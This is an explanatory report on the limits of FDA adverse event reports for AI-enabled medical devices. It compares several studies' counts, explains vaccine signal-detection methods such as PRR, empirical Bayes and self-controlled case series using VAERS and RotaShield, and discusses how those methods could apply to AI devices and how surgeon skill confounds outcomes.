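A report can have every required code and still contain almost no information. IMDRF notes that a manufacturer that knows only the device's name can submit a "fully and correctly coded" report by using the codes for unknown answers. IMDRF prefers these codes to blanks, because a blank might mean the reporter overlooked the question. Since its 2024 changes, FDA's electronic system has rejected manufacturers' initial reports if any required code is missing, so a firm that might once have left a box empty now has to enter a code.

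If a manufacturer has not finished investigating the missed bleed by the 30-day deadline, it could enter "false negative result" for the problem and "pending" for the findings and conclusion. The guide does not allow the pending codes in a final report, but the manufacturer could replace them with "Cause Not Established".

The device problem code can be just as uninformative. One option, "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem", is sometimes accurate, because a patient can react badly to a sound implant. But harm from an AI error that nobody noticed would fit the same code. Follow-up reports can help. The public database adds their codes to the earlier ones, so a report marked "insufficient" may later gain a more informative code.

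Counting only reports coded "Computer Software Problem" would miss many software failures. One category of clinical calculators and data-processing modules had 710 reports from 2020 to 2025. In FDA's tally of their problem codes, 211 reports had the code for incorrect or imprecise results, 101 had "Computer Software Problem" and 64 had "Application Program Problem". Although these products process data, reporters coded the wrong result more often than the software that may have produced it. Only 28 reports had "Insufficient Information", but none of the other three codes shows whether a product used AI.

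### Why a list of AI devices is not enough

The report form has no field for whether a device uses AI, so researchers who study AI devices in MAUDE have to start from something like FDA's published list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. An analyst could match reports to this list by brand name or authorisation number. But the list is not comprehensive, so a device missing from it may still contain AI.

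Matching by authorisation number can also produce false matches. If a product has several numbers and the manufacturer cannot tell which applies, FDA instructs it to enter the most recent. Suppose a scanner gained an AI function under its latest authorisation. A report about an older unit without that function could carry the new number, and an analyst would count it as a report on an AI device.

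A correct match shows only that the product contains AI. If the motorised table of a listed CT scanner crushes a patient's finger, the report will match the list even though the AI component had nothing to do with the injury. A patient could also be harmed by a poor image taken while the AI function was off. The list can reduce millions of reports to a number that people could read, but they would still need the narratives to learn whether the AI was on and what it did.

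## What researchers found in MAUDE reports on AI devices

Several teams have searched MAUDE for reports on AI devices, and their totals range from 266 to 1,401. Much of the difference comes from which products they counted as AI devices and how they matched reports to those products.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites the analysis with the smallest total, which covers January 2015 to October 2021. The researchers began with 508 products that earlier articles and a radiology database had listed as AI devices. They searched by authorisation number, but few reports carried one, so they also searched by manufacturer and device name and looked up consumer products by hand. They then checked each product's FDA documents and marketing material and dropped the product if neither mentioned machine learning or a similar method, which left 266 reports on 25 devices.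 The search had returned 11,848 results for one of the dropped products, so a single wrongly listed product could have made up most of the total.

Other teams relied on FDA's list of AI devices. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, took the 691 devices that FDA had authorised by July 2023 and matched reports by authorisation number. They found 489 reports, on only 36 of the devices. By the time Reuters made its count, the list had grown to 1,357 devices. Its investigation, republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports. The total number of devices is now just over 1,500, according to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*

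| Search | Devices | How it matched reports | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 266-report analysis | 508, then screened for AI | Authorisation number, manufacturer and device name | 2015 to October 2021 | 266 |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | Links to FDA's authorisation files | 2010 to 2023 | 943 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Authorisation number | Up to November 2024 | 489 |
| Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News | 1,357 | Not stated | 2021 to October 2025 | 1,401 |

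The searches also found different products. In the 266-report analysis, one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports, or 69%. In Babic and colleagues' sample, the products with the most reports were a system that identifies microbes (319) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275). No other product type in that sample has more than 101 reports, so at least 83 of the 184 mammography reports must be missing from it. The mammography machine may not have been on FDA's list, or it may have been one of the two listed devices that Babic and colleagues left out because FDA had authorised them by a different route.

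A study's total can depend heavily on whether it counts glucose meters as AI devices. The 266-report analysis excluded them because their FDA documents gave no sign of machine learning, although separate AI software could analyse their readings. Babic and colleagues included the Dario monitor, and without it their total would fall by 29%. FDA's list does not settle which choice was right. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) note in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that the list's threshold for counting a device as AI is unclear. After reading the supporting documents for some of the listed devices, they doubted that all of them belonged there.

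Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Lin and colleagues found about half as many reports as Babic and colleagues, even though Lin's team included devices authorised as early as 1995 and searched MAUDE almost a year after the period covered by the other study. Babic and colleagues had more devices, but neither paper gives enough detail to show whether that explains the gap.

Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of their reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table does not support the 98% figure, because the four largest product types account for only 776 of the 943 reports (82%). Four devices could account for more than that only if at least one was listed under several product types. With either figure, an average across the sample mostly describes a few products.

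### What went wrong

The 266-report analysis traced 218 of the reports (82%) to data input. In 203 of these, the machine had captured no data. Most of those 203 reports described mechanical failures, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself, a broken part or an electrical fault. The other 15 involved flawed data that an AI component might then have processed.

Another 11% of the reports described problems within the device, including 25 algorithm errors. Heart monitors misread rhythms, insulin software recommended higher doses than expected, and a contraceptive app predicted ovulation on the wrong day. These 25 reports make up 9% of the sample, but if none involved the mammography machine, they would make up 30% of the 82 reports on other devices. One unreliable machine, or one manufacturer that reported every fault, could therefore have made algorithm errors look about a third as common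 as they were among reports on the other devices.

Most of the algorithms in a medical device do not use machine learning, so an algorithm error is not necessarily an AI error. HeartFlow's software uses deep learning to trace the heart's arteries, and a physics model then calculates the blood flow. A human analyst can also affect the result, and HeartFlow blamed a false negative from 2019 on an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues report that doctors in that case urgently referred the patient for a procedure to examine the heart's arteries from inside. A doctor who received the wrong result could not have known whether the deep learning, the physics model or the analyst had caused the error.

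The remaining 7% of the reports concerned how people used the device. Ten of these 18 reports described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports on device problems, so reports of use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This may not mean that user error is more dangerous than device failure, because the reporting rules could produce much of the difference. Manufacturers must report some harmless malfunctions, but a user's harmless mistake usually isn't a malfunction, so they don't have to report it. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, so the sample probably contains many harmless malfunctions and few harmless mistakes.

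It can also be hard to decide what counts as user error. Five people had heart attacks around the time that a home heart monitor reported a normal rhythm. One of them delayed going to hospital because of the result and later wrote that the delay had probably caused more damage. The monitor was designed to detect irregular rhythms, and a person can have a regular rhythm during a heart attack. The manufacturer attributed the events to user error because, according to its label, the device did not detect heart attacks. The AI may have classified all five rhythms correctly, but a user could still take "normal" to mean that nothing was wrong.

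Sometimes the manufacturer and the reporter disagree about whether the device made an error. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to reduce false alerts, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It said some of the other incidents involved the display of data rather than the AI, and it had told FDA that "user confusion" caused some of them. According to Tuoi Tre News, the company would not fully explain what went wrong in each case.

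If Medtronic is right, a researcher who counted all 16 reports as AI failures would be wrong about 15 of them. The company is much better placed to investigate than the reporters are, but it has an interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot check its conclusion from the reports.

### How many reports concern the AI itself

Handley and colleagues (2024), in *npj Digital Medicine*, reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. They judged 25.2% to be potentially related to the AI and about 40% to be unrelated, while 34.5% contained too little information to tell. If all the unclear reports did involve the AI, the AI-related share would be about 60%. It could also be below 25%, because "potentially related" does not mean that the AI was at fault.

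Reuters found that at least 115 of its 1,401 reports, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Reuters counted what the reports mentioned and did not try to judge whether AI was involved, so its figure does not contradict the 25%. A search for such words would include a report of a scanner that failed to start because of an ordinary software bug, and would miss a report that described only a monitor failing to detect a pause in someone's heartbeat.

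Few reports are as direct as one on Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images. The reporter wrote that its "ai algorithm is faulty" and that it mislabelled parts of the fetus. The report did not describe harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, responded that the report did not indicate any safety issue. Outside readers do not have the images that could show who was right.

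Most of the reports describe malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths, so these percentages don't measure the AI's share of harm. Malfunctions made up 91% of reports in Babic and colleagues' sample, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Lin and colleagues found 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. AI errors are also harder to notice than mechanical failures, so the AI's share of reports may be well below its share of harm, but the reports cannot show by how much.

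### Missing details and doubtful deaths

Babic and colleagues measured how often four basic facts were missing from the reports. They counted a field as missing if it was blank or contained "no information".

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
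| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the paper's counts of 509 blank entries and 101 marked "no information" add up to 65% of 943. That is still well above the 43% for devices generally. The location of the event, however, is missing from nearly all device reports, so its absence has little to do with AI.

The other gaps may not have much to do with AI either. Over a quarter of the sample concerns a glucose monitor that people use at home, and its manufacturer often could not get more information from users. One user refused to troubleshoot with the company's staff. In another report, the manufacturer said it had tried several times to contact the user and received no reply. A glucose monitor without AI might have produced equally incomplete reports.

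These gaps matter more when a product's software changes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software updates. If a report gives neither the software version nor the date of the event, an investigator may count an old model's failures together with those of its replacement.

The outcome field can also be misleading. Babic and colleagues' sample contains two deaths, both of Dario monitor users. In November 2018 a woman called the company to report that her husband had died, and later clarified that his death was unrelated to the device. In February 2019 another user's husband reported the user's death, and that report listed many health complications but gave no indication that the monitor was involved.

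Babic and colleagues regard both classifications as wrong. As they describe FDA's rule, a report belongs in the death category only if the reporter believes the device caused or may have caused the death. The second report does not rule out the monitor, though, because a lack of evidence against it does not establish what the person died of. Either way, someone who counted deaths without reading the narratives would have counted two in reports on AI devices, although neither report contained evidence that AI had caused the death.

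The 266-report analysis found the opposite error. FDA's data listed one event as a death, but a report classified as "other" mentioned a second. In it, an anonymous reporter complained that insulin-dosing software lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively, and described "several unfortunate outcomes including one patient death". The report gave no details of individual cases, and the manufacturer could not confirm them.

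### What recalls add

A recall, in which a company removes or corrects a product, is usually stronger evidence of a fault than an unverified report. Studies of recalls also agree more closely. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%). The figure was 5.8% in Lin and colleagues' sample. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a third study, which linked 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. These three recall rates are shares of products, so they do not show how often any product failed in use.

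Ren and colleagues also checked whether there were reports about recalled devices before or after the recall. They searched MAUDE by manufacturer and device name, and searched safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
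| Both | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |

Devices with reports in MAUDE were more likely to have been recalled, which suggests that the reports contain useful information. Yet 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching MAUDE report. Some reports may have been filed under a different product name, and some companies may have found the fault in their own tests before anyone complained. Still, a regulator relying on MAUDE reports matched this way would have had no warning about these 29 devices.

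The association does not show that reports led to recalls. Ren and colleagues recorded whether a device had any report by August 2024, so some reports may have followed a recall and the publicity around it. Widely used devices are also likely to attract more reports and give their manufacturers more chances to find a fault.

Usage problems and insufficient information stood out among the types of reported problem. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that the hazard of recall (the chance of a recall at any given time) was 3.3 times as high for devices with usage problems and 3.1 times as high for devices whose reports had the code for insufficient information. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% credible intervals of 0.97 to 10.7 and 0.90 to 12.9 respectively, so the data are compatible with no increase. But companies had recalled nine of the 18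 devices with the insufficient information code, which is a good reason not to discard uninformative reports as harmless.

Recalls do not separate AI faults from other device faults either. Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of 113 recalls to software issues, including delays, incorrect doses and scans sent to multiple patients. Other recalls involved scanners loud enough to risk hearing loss and lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head. All of these products were on FDA's list of AI devices, but the grease problem did not involve a trained model.

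### Why the counts are not rates

Babic and colleagues found only two reports on the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely. Both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither failure led to a severe outcome, but a similar failure could kill someone. The Dario monitor had 275 reports, and many of its malfunction reports described user mistakes, such as testing with an expired cartridge of strips. Ranking the two products by number of reports would make WAVE look much safer, but the reports cannot show which product fails more often.

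Two reports are still enough to show that an alert can fail to reach the person who needs it, and a hospital can test for that. The same is true of the heart monitor that people misunderstood and the insulin software that may have acted too aggressively. Reports can reveal such problems even when nobody knows how common they are. They are less useful for problems that no single case would reveal, such as a model whose predicted probabilities are too high across many patients. This is partly why Babic and colleagues propose regular updates from manufacturers in addition to reports of individual events.

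Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues found reports on 7.1% of the devices authorised before 2021 but only 2.0% of those authorised later. The newer devices had had less time to accumulate reports, and the study did not measure how much hospitals used either group, so the difference does not establish that newer AI is safer.

In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) described their plan for a larger review, which could give a fuller picture of the kinds of failure. They planned to search reports from the United States and Australia and safety notices from the United Kingdom. They expected to find particularly few reports of indirect harm, and to submit their results for publication by the end of 2024.

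The results do not appear to have been published. In February 2026 Ong and colleagues, from the same research group, described the work but cited only the plan. The group had tried to automate the analysis with language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough for such complex reports, so they had to screen reports by hand and analyse only a sample when there were too many.

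## How vaccine reports are tested for coincidence

When millions of people receive a vaccine, some fall ill in the following weeks for unrelated reasons, and VAERS accepts reports of those illnesses too. Infants in the United States usually have their vaccines between two and six months of age, which is also when the risk of high fevers, seizures and sudden infant death is greatest, according to the data guide on the VAERS website. Some infants would have had a seizure that week even without an injection.

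During a measles outbreak in 2015, an online article used VAERS reports to claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused over 100 US deaths in a decade. *Safety monitoring in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Shimabukuro, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes how physicians at CDC and FDA reviewed the full reports along with medical records, autopsy reports and death certificates. Many reports described children who already had serious illnesses, or deaths from causes probably unrelated to the vaccine, such as accidents. The physicians found no pattern suggesting that the vaccine was responsible.

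VAERS received about 30,000 US reports a year from 2011 to 2014, too many to examine each one closely. The contractor that handles the reports requested medical records only for the 7% that were serious. To find patterns worth investigating, analysts compare the reports with what they would expect from coincidence alone.

### How many cases chance would produce

The calculation needs a *background rate*, which is how often the illness occurs in similar people who have not just had the vaccine:

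expected cases = people vaccinated × background rate × length of the time window

Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine, and an illness normally strikes one person in 100,000 each year. In the six weeks (42 days) after vaccination, chance alone would produce:

10,000,000 × (1 / 100,000) × (42 / 365) ≈ 11.5 cases

A harmless vaccine would therefore be followed by 11 or 12 cases, give or take a few. Chance would produce 20 or more only about once in 70 times, so 20 confirmed cases would be a reason to investigate.

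Regulators, however, have only the cases that people report. If people report 12% of cases, as they did for Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2012–13 flu vaccine, coincidence would produce only one or two reports. Twelve reports would imply about 100 cases, almost nine times the expected number. Shimabukuro and colleagues therefore treat a reporting rate that only approaches the background rate as a possible warning.

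The number of people vaccinated is also uncertain. CDC says it usually isn't available, except for COVID-19 vaccines during the public health emergency. Analysts often use the number of doses distributed instead. Some of those doses are never given, so this method overstates the expected count and can make a harmful vaccine look safer.

### Comparing reports with other reports

For disproportionality, which needs no such number, analysts sort the reports into four groups:

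| | Mention the event | Do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine of interest | a | b |
| Comparison vaccines | c | d |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the share of reports that mention the event, and the *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares the odds:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

Suppose VAERS holds 1,000 reports on vaccine A, of which 12 mention facial paralysis, and 40,000 reports on other vaccines, of which 120 mention it. The shares are 1.2% and 0.3%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is (12 × 39,880) ÷ (988 × 120), or 4.04. The two ratios are close because few reports mention facial paralysis.

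Shimabukuro and colleagues give three conditions for a statistical signal: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the four counts differ from the counts expected if the vaccine and the event were unrelated. Here it is about 25, so vaccine A meets all three conditions. Researchers still use these thresholds. González Mariño (2026) applied them to 11 Guillain-Barré cases in *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*.

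A high ratio may reflect a side effect that is already known. The nasal spray flu vaccine probably has a larger share of reports about congestion than the injected one, but trials had shown that it causes congestion. A low ratio can also be misleading. If vaccine A received another 2,000 reports because it gave so many people sore arms, the same 12 reports of facial paralysis would be only 0.4% of its total. The PRR would fall to 1.3, although the risk of paralysis had not changed.

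Small numbers cause a different problem. If chance would produce 0.05 reports of some rare event and one arrives, the ratio of reports to expected reports is 20. It is also 20 if chance would produce two reports and 40 arrive, but the second result is far more convincing. FDA therefore uses empirical Bayesian methods on VAERS data, according to FDA's *Data Mining at the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research*. These methods pull each ratio towards the values typical of the whole database, and they pull hardest when there are few reports. A simplified version adds one to both numbers:

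adjusted ratio = (reports + 1) ÷ (expected reports + 1)

After this adjustment, the single report gives a ratio of 1.9, while the 40 reports give 13.7. The measure used in practice, the *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM), estimates the size of the adjustment from all the product-event pairs in the database and averages the plausible ratios for each pair. It reduces false alarms, but a rare, real danger may need several more reports before it stands out.

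### How one product can hide another's signal

Products with many reports can distort the comparison group. Suppose vaccine B is already known to cause facial paralysis, and 480 of its 10,000 reports mention the condition.

| | Reports | Mention facial paralysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Other vaccines, without B | 40,000 | 120 | 0.3% |
| Other vaccines, with B | 50,000 | 600 | 1.2% |

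Including vaccine B reduces vaccine A's PRR from 4 to 1, so the signal disappears. This effect is called *masking*. Shrinkage does not correct it, because the expected number of reports for vaccine A rises to 12, which is the number received. Removing vaccine B's reports would reveal the signal again, but an analyst who screens thousands of events may not know which product to remove for each one. Some newer methods use regression to adjust for many products at once.

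Masking became a political dispute in 2026. *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report, Will Hold Hearing* (Office of Senator Ron Johnson, 2026) describes a report by the Republican majority on a Senate subcommittee. The majority alleges that Ana Szarfman, who helped develop FDA's data-mining system, told senior officials in 2021 about a method that adjusts for masking, and that they chose not to use it for COVID-19 vaccines. The source is partisan, and its allegations about officials' motives need more caution than its statistical point, since masking is a recognised weakness of the standard methods. The additional alerts from the adjusted method would still have needed the usual follow-up before anyone could say that a vaccine had caused harm.

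### A signal that follow-up confirmed

The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against the stomach virus rotavirus, in August 1998. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others developed intussusception, a type of bowel blockage. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but it was enough for a mention on the label and a request that doctors report any cases.

By 7 July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* set out the expected count. The manufacturer estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June, and New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants per 100,000 each year for the condition before the vaccine existed. In the week after a dose, chance would produce:

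1,500,000 × (51 / 100,000) × (7 / 365) ≈ 15 cases

VAERS had reports of only 11 such cases from the same period. On a simple comparison of observed with expected, the vaccine looked safe.

CDC was worried anyway, because it knew that reporting was incomplete. The timing was also suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after the first of the three doses. People are more likely to report an illness that comes soon after a vaccination, which could explain some of this clustering. But VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years.

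CDC then turned to data that did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. In Minnesota, investigators searched hospital records for every case. They found three infants who had fallen ill within a week of vaccination, compared with about 0.5 expected at the New York rate. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infants a year, based on a single case, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. After adjusting for age, researchers estimated that the risk was 5.7 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 50.

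On 16 July CDC recommended postponing the vaccine, though it said the data suggested a causal link but did not establish one. A pause would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and CDC expected better data before then.

The larger studies found a strong association. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes a case-control study in 19 states that compared 429 infants with intussusception to 1,763 similar infants without it. Vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 110). A separate study of 463,277 children in managed care found that they were 30 times as likely. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. In October 1999 the manufacturer recalled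 the vaccine and CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation.

By the end of the year, VAERS had received 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August, and investigators had confirmed 98 of them. Most of the increase was probably stimulated reporting, and in this case the publicity led people to report real harms they had not reported earlier. The reporting fraction in early July must therefore have been very low.

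The first rotavirus signal came from clustering in time and a comparison with background rates. Disproportionality has also led to confirmed findings. In the 2010–11 flu season, it drew attention to fever-related seizures in young children after one flu vaccine. Electronic health record monitoring detected a related increase, and another study measured the risk. All the children in the VAERS reports recovered fully.

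### A suspicion that follow-up did not support

In 2005, a few months after adolescents in the United States began receiving a new meningococcal vaccine, doctors diagnosed Guillain-Barré syndrome in five of them two to four weeks after vaccination. FDA recommended against giving the vaccine to people who had previously had the syndrome and asked for further studies, according to *Do Vaccines Have a Role as a Cause of Autoimmune Neurological Syndromes?*

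*Meningococcal Vaccination*, CDC's 2020 recommendations, describes two studies that looked back at vaccinated people and found no cases of the syndrome in the six weeks after 2.3 million doses. If one adolescent in 100,000 developed the syndrome each year, chance would have produced two or three cases, so finding none doesn't prove that the risk is zero. But researchers estimated that any extra risk was below 0.66 cases per million adolescents vaccinated, and in 2010 CDC's advisers removed their precaution.

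The statistical signal has nevertheless persisted. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* applied four disproportionality measures to 21 years of VAERS data, and the vaccine exceeded the threshold on all of them. It had 43 reports of the syndrome and an ROR of 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.51 to 4.57). The early publicity may have encouraged doctors to report cases after this vaccine that they would not have reported after another. The comparison group may also include many reports on infants, who rarely develop the syndrome. The confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if either bias had produced the whole signal.

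### Using patients as their own controls

Comparisons between vaccinated and unvaccinated people can be confounded, because the groups may differ in health, income or how often they see a doctor. A *self-controlled case series* avoids much of this confounding by studying only people who had both the vaccine and the illness, and comparing how often the illness began in a risk window after vaccination with how often it began at other times in the same people.

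Suppose researchers follow 30 such patients for a year each. Ten fell ill in the 42 days after vaccination and 20 in the other 323 days. The rate ratio is:

(10 / 42) ÷ (20 / 323) ≈ 3.8

If vaccination had no effect, only three or four of the 30 would be expected to fall ill in the window. A patient's sex, genes and long-term illnesses are the same inside and outside the window, so they cannot explain the difference.

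Age and season change between the periods being compared, so researchers have to adjust for them. In the Minnesota rotavirus data, the median age of infants with intussusception was four months among the vaccinated and seven months among the unvaccinated. The risk of intussusception changes as infants grow, so part of any difference between two periods of an infant's life could be due to age. This comparison can also mislead if the illness affects whether or when someone is vaccinated. For example, a doctor might postpone a sick child's injection, which would make the weeks just before vaccination look unusually healthy.

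CDC included a case-series analysis in its 1999 investigation, and the design is now common. When India introduced a rotavirus vaccine in 2016, researchers combined case-series analysis with a comparison of intussusception patients and children hospitalized for other reasons, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In England, *Adverse events following first and second dose COVID-19 vaccination in England* (2023) applied the design to a national surveillance platform.

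### What CDC and FDA do in 2026

FDA still uses data mining only to generate hypotheses. It warns that a problem can exist without a disproportionate number of reports, and that a second product taken at the same time can produce a false alert. When CDC finds a signal, its scientists may investigate it through the Vaccine Safety Datalink or its Clinical Immunization Safety Assessment project.

Since 8 May 2025, the downloadable VAERS files have included follow-up reports on cases already in the system, which may come from a different person than the original report. CDC cautions that these are not additional adverse events. An outside analyst who counts every row will count some cases twice, and the ratios will be wrong if some kinds of event get more follow-up reports than others.

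HHS, the department that includes CDC and FDA, announced further changes on 8 October (HHS, 2026). CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece by the physician Jake Scott, lists four: a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS, a requirement for electronic health records to capture such events, and reporting by phone. Scott welcomes easier reporting but objects that, through the payments and the clinic, HHS would collect opinions about cause without checking them.

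Like publicity, the payments could increase reports without any change in harm. Disproportionality analysis might not correct for this, because the payments would give doctors a new reason to report suspected injuries but wouldn't encourage patients to report sore arms. Serious events could then make up a larger share of the reports on every vaccine.

### Would the same tests work for AI?

These methods depend on facts that vaccine records usually contain. The public VAERS files have fields for vaccine type, manufacturer, batch, dose number, vaccination date and the date the illness began, according to *A comparative analysis on serious adverse events reported for COVID-19 vaccines*. The equivalent facts for an AI device are often missing or hard to define.

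| Fact needed | Vaccines | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| Exact product | Manufacturer and batch | Product name, often without the model version |
| Time of exposure | Date of the injection | One output, or many outputs over months |
| Plausible delay before harm | Often days or weeks | Hours for a missed bleed, perhaps years for a missed tumour |
| Number of uses | Doses distributed, sometimes doses given | Rarely available to the regulator |
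| Background rate | How often the illness occurs | How often the same error occurs without AI |

The model version would be the easiest missing detail to add, and it would make disproportionality much more informative. In IMDRF's coding example, software began missing pneumonia in version 2.3. If 18 of 60 reports on version 2.3 mentioned missed pneumonia, compared with 5 of 100 on version 2.2, the PRR would be 30% ÷ 5%, or 6. Many of the same hospitals would have used both versions, so differences between hospitals that buy AI and those that don't would affect this comparison less than a comparison with other products.

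Masking would still be a danger, because a few products dominate the reports on AI devices. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports in the smallest of the MAUDE analyses, and 203 of the 266 described a failure to capture any data. If all 184 of the machine's reports described that failure, so did 19 of the 82 reports on other devices, or 23%, compared with 76% for the whole sample. A new device with the same failure in half its reports would have a PRR of 0.7 against the whole sample, but 2.2 with the mammography machine excluded.

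Expected counts are harder to apply to AI. For a vaccine, the background rate is how often an illness ordinarily occurs, which researchers can often find in medical records. For triage software, the background rate is how often radiologists would have read a bleed late without the software. Suppose hospitals run a million head scans through the software, 2% of the scans show a bleed, and hospitals without the software read 1% of bleeds more than two hours late. The expected number of late readings is 200. To count the actual late readings, the regulator would need active surveillance, using hospital records of when each scan arrived and when someone opened it.

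It is also less clear with AI who has been exposed. A vaccine's side effects usually occur in the person who received it, but triage software can harm a patient by moving other people's scans ahead of theirs. Comparing patients whose scans were flagged with those whose scans were not would fail to show the software's effect, because it changed the waiting times of both groups. Researchers would have to compare whole hospitals or time periods with and without the software.

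Self-controlled designs suit AI functions that people switch on and off. Suppose a group of patients has 12 episodes of dangerously low blood sugar in 6,000 hours with an insulin pump's AI function on, and 3 in 3,000 hours with it off. The rate is twice as high with the function on. The same patients are in both periods, but they might switch the function on when their blood sugar is already unstable, so researchers would also need the readings from just before each switch. A hospital could serve as its own control before and after an update to its triage software. That comparison would fail if the hospital had bought a new scanner or lost its night-shift radiologist in the same month.

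Delayed harm is the hardest to detect with any of these methods. In the opening example, chance alone would produce 11.5 cases in six weeks and 100 in a full year. Twenty extra cases would be obvious on top of 11.5, but on top of 100 they would be only about twice the typical random variation. According to CDC, investigators could establish the cause in the RotaShield case partly because a distinctive illness appeared soon after vaccination, and disorders that develop slowly are harder to study.

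Many AI errors cause harm that appears slowly. If software scores a small tumour as normal, a doctor may find the cancer two years later, after the manufacturer has replaced the model several times. A risk score in a patient's record may influence several doctors over many months, leaving no clear period without exposure to compare. A study like the managed care study of RotaShield could work for such cases. Researchers would follow patients whose scans did and did not go through the AI and compare their outcomes over several years. They would need to record the AI state at the time of each scan, because few hospitals could reconstruct it two years later.

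## Surgeon skill as a rival explanation

A comparison of patients treated with and without AI also has to account for who treated them. One surgeon may have twice as many complications as another with the same equipment. If the two use AI at different rates, the difference in their complications will look like an effect of the AI. Nobody can detect this from device reports, because the form has no field for the operator's experience.

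### How much skill matters

For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan to submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated the skill in each video without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the ratings with the outcomes of more than 10,000 patients.

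| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Patients who died | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Patients who needed another operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had 2.8 times the complication rate of the highest-rated quarter. Skill may not explain all of that difference, because the best surgeons may also have had better assistants or worked in better hospitals. Each quarter contained only five surgeons. All 20 had volunteered, according to UTMB, a Texas medical school. Surgeons who doubted their own skill may have been less willing to send in a video, so the full range of skill may be wider than the study suggests.

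A surgeon's skill rating for one operation may be a poor guide to their results in another. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal that published the study, warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of surgery. It did not hold even for another weight-loss operation, sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* grouped surgeons by their ratings for gastric bypass and compared their complication rates in sleeve gastrectomy. The rates were 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons, 6.4% for the middle group and 5.5% for the bottom group, and chance could easily explain differences that small.

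Researchers who want to adjust for skill need to measure it in the operation they are studying. They may also need to measure experience with the device, because a surgeon who has performed sinus operations for 20 years is still a beginner with a newly installed navigation system.

Practice with a device seems to matter, but its effect is hard to isolate. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 1,914 MAUDE reports on the da Vinci surgical robot from 2003 to 2009. They found that malfunctions and switches to open surgery declined with more experience and newer models, while the number of injuries did not change and the number of deaths rose. Surgeons gained experience while the newer models were arriving, so either could have produced the decline.

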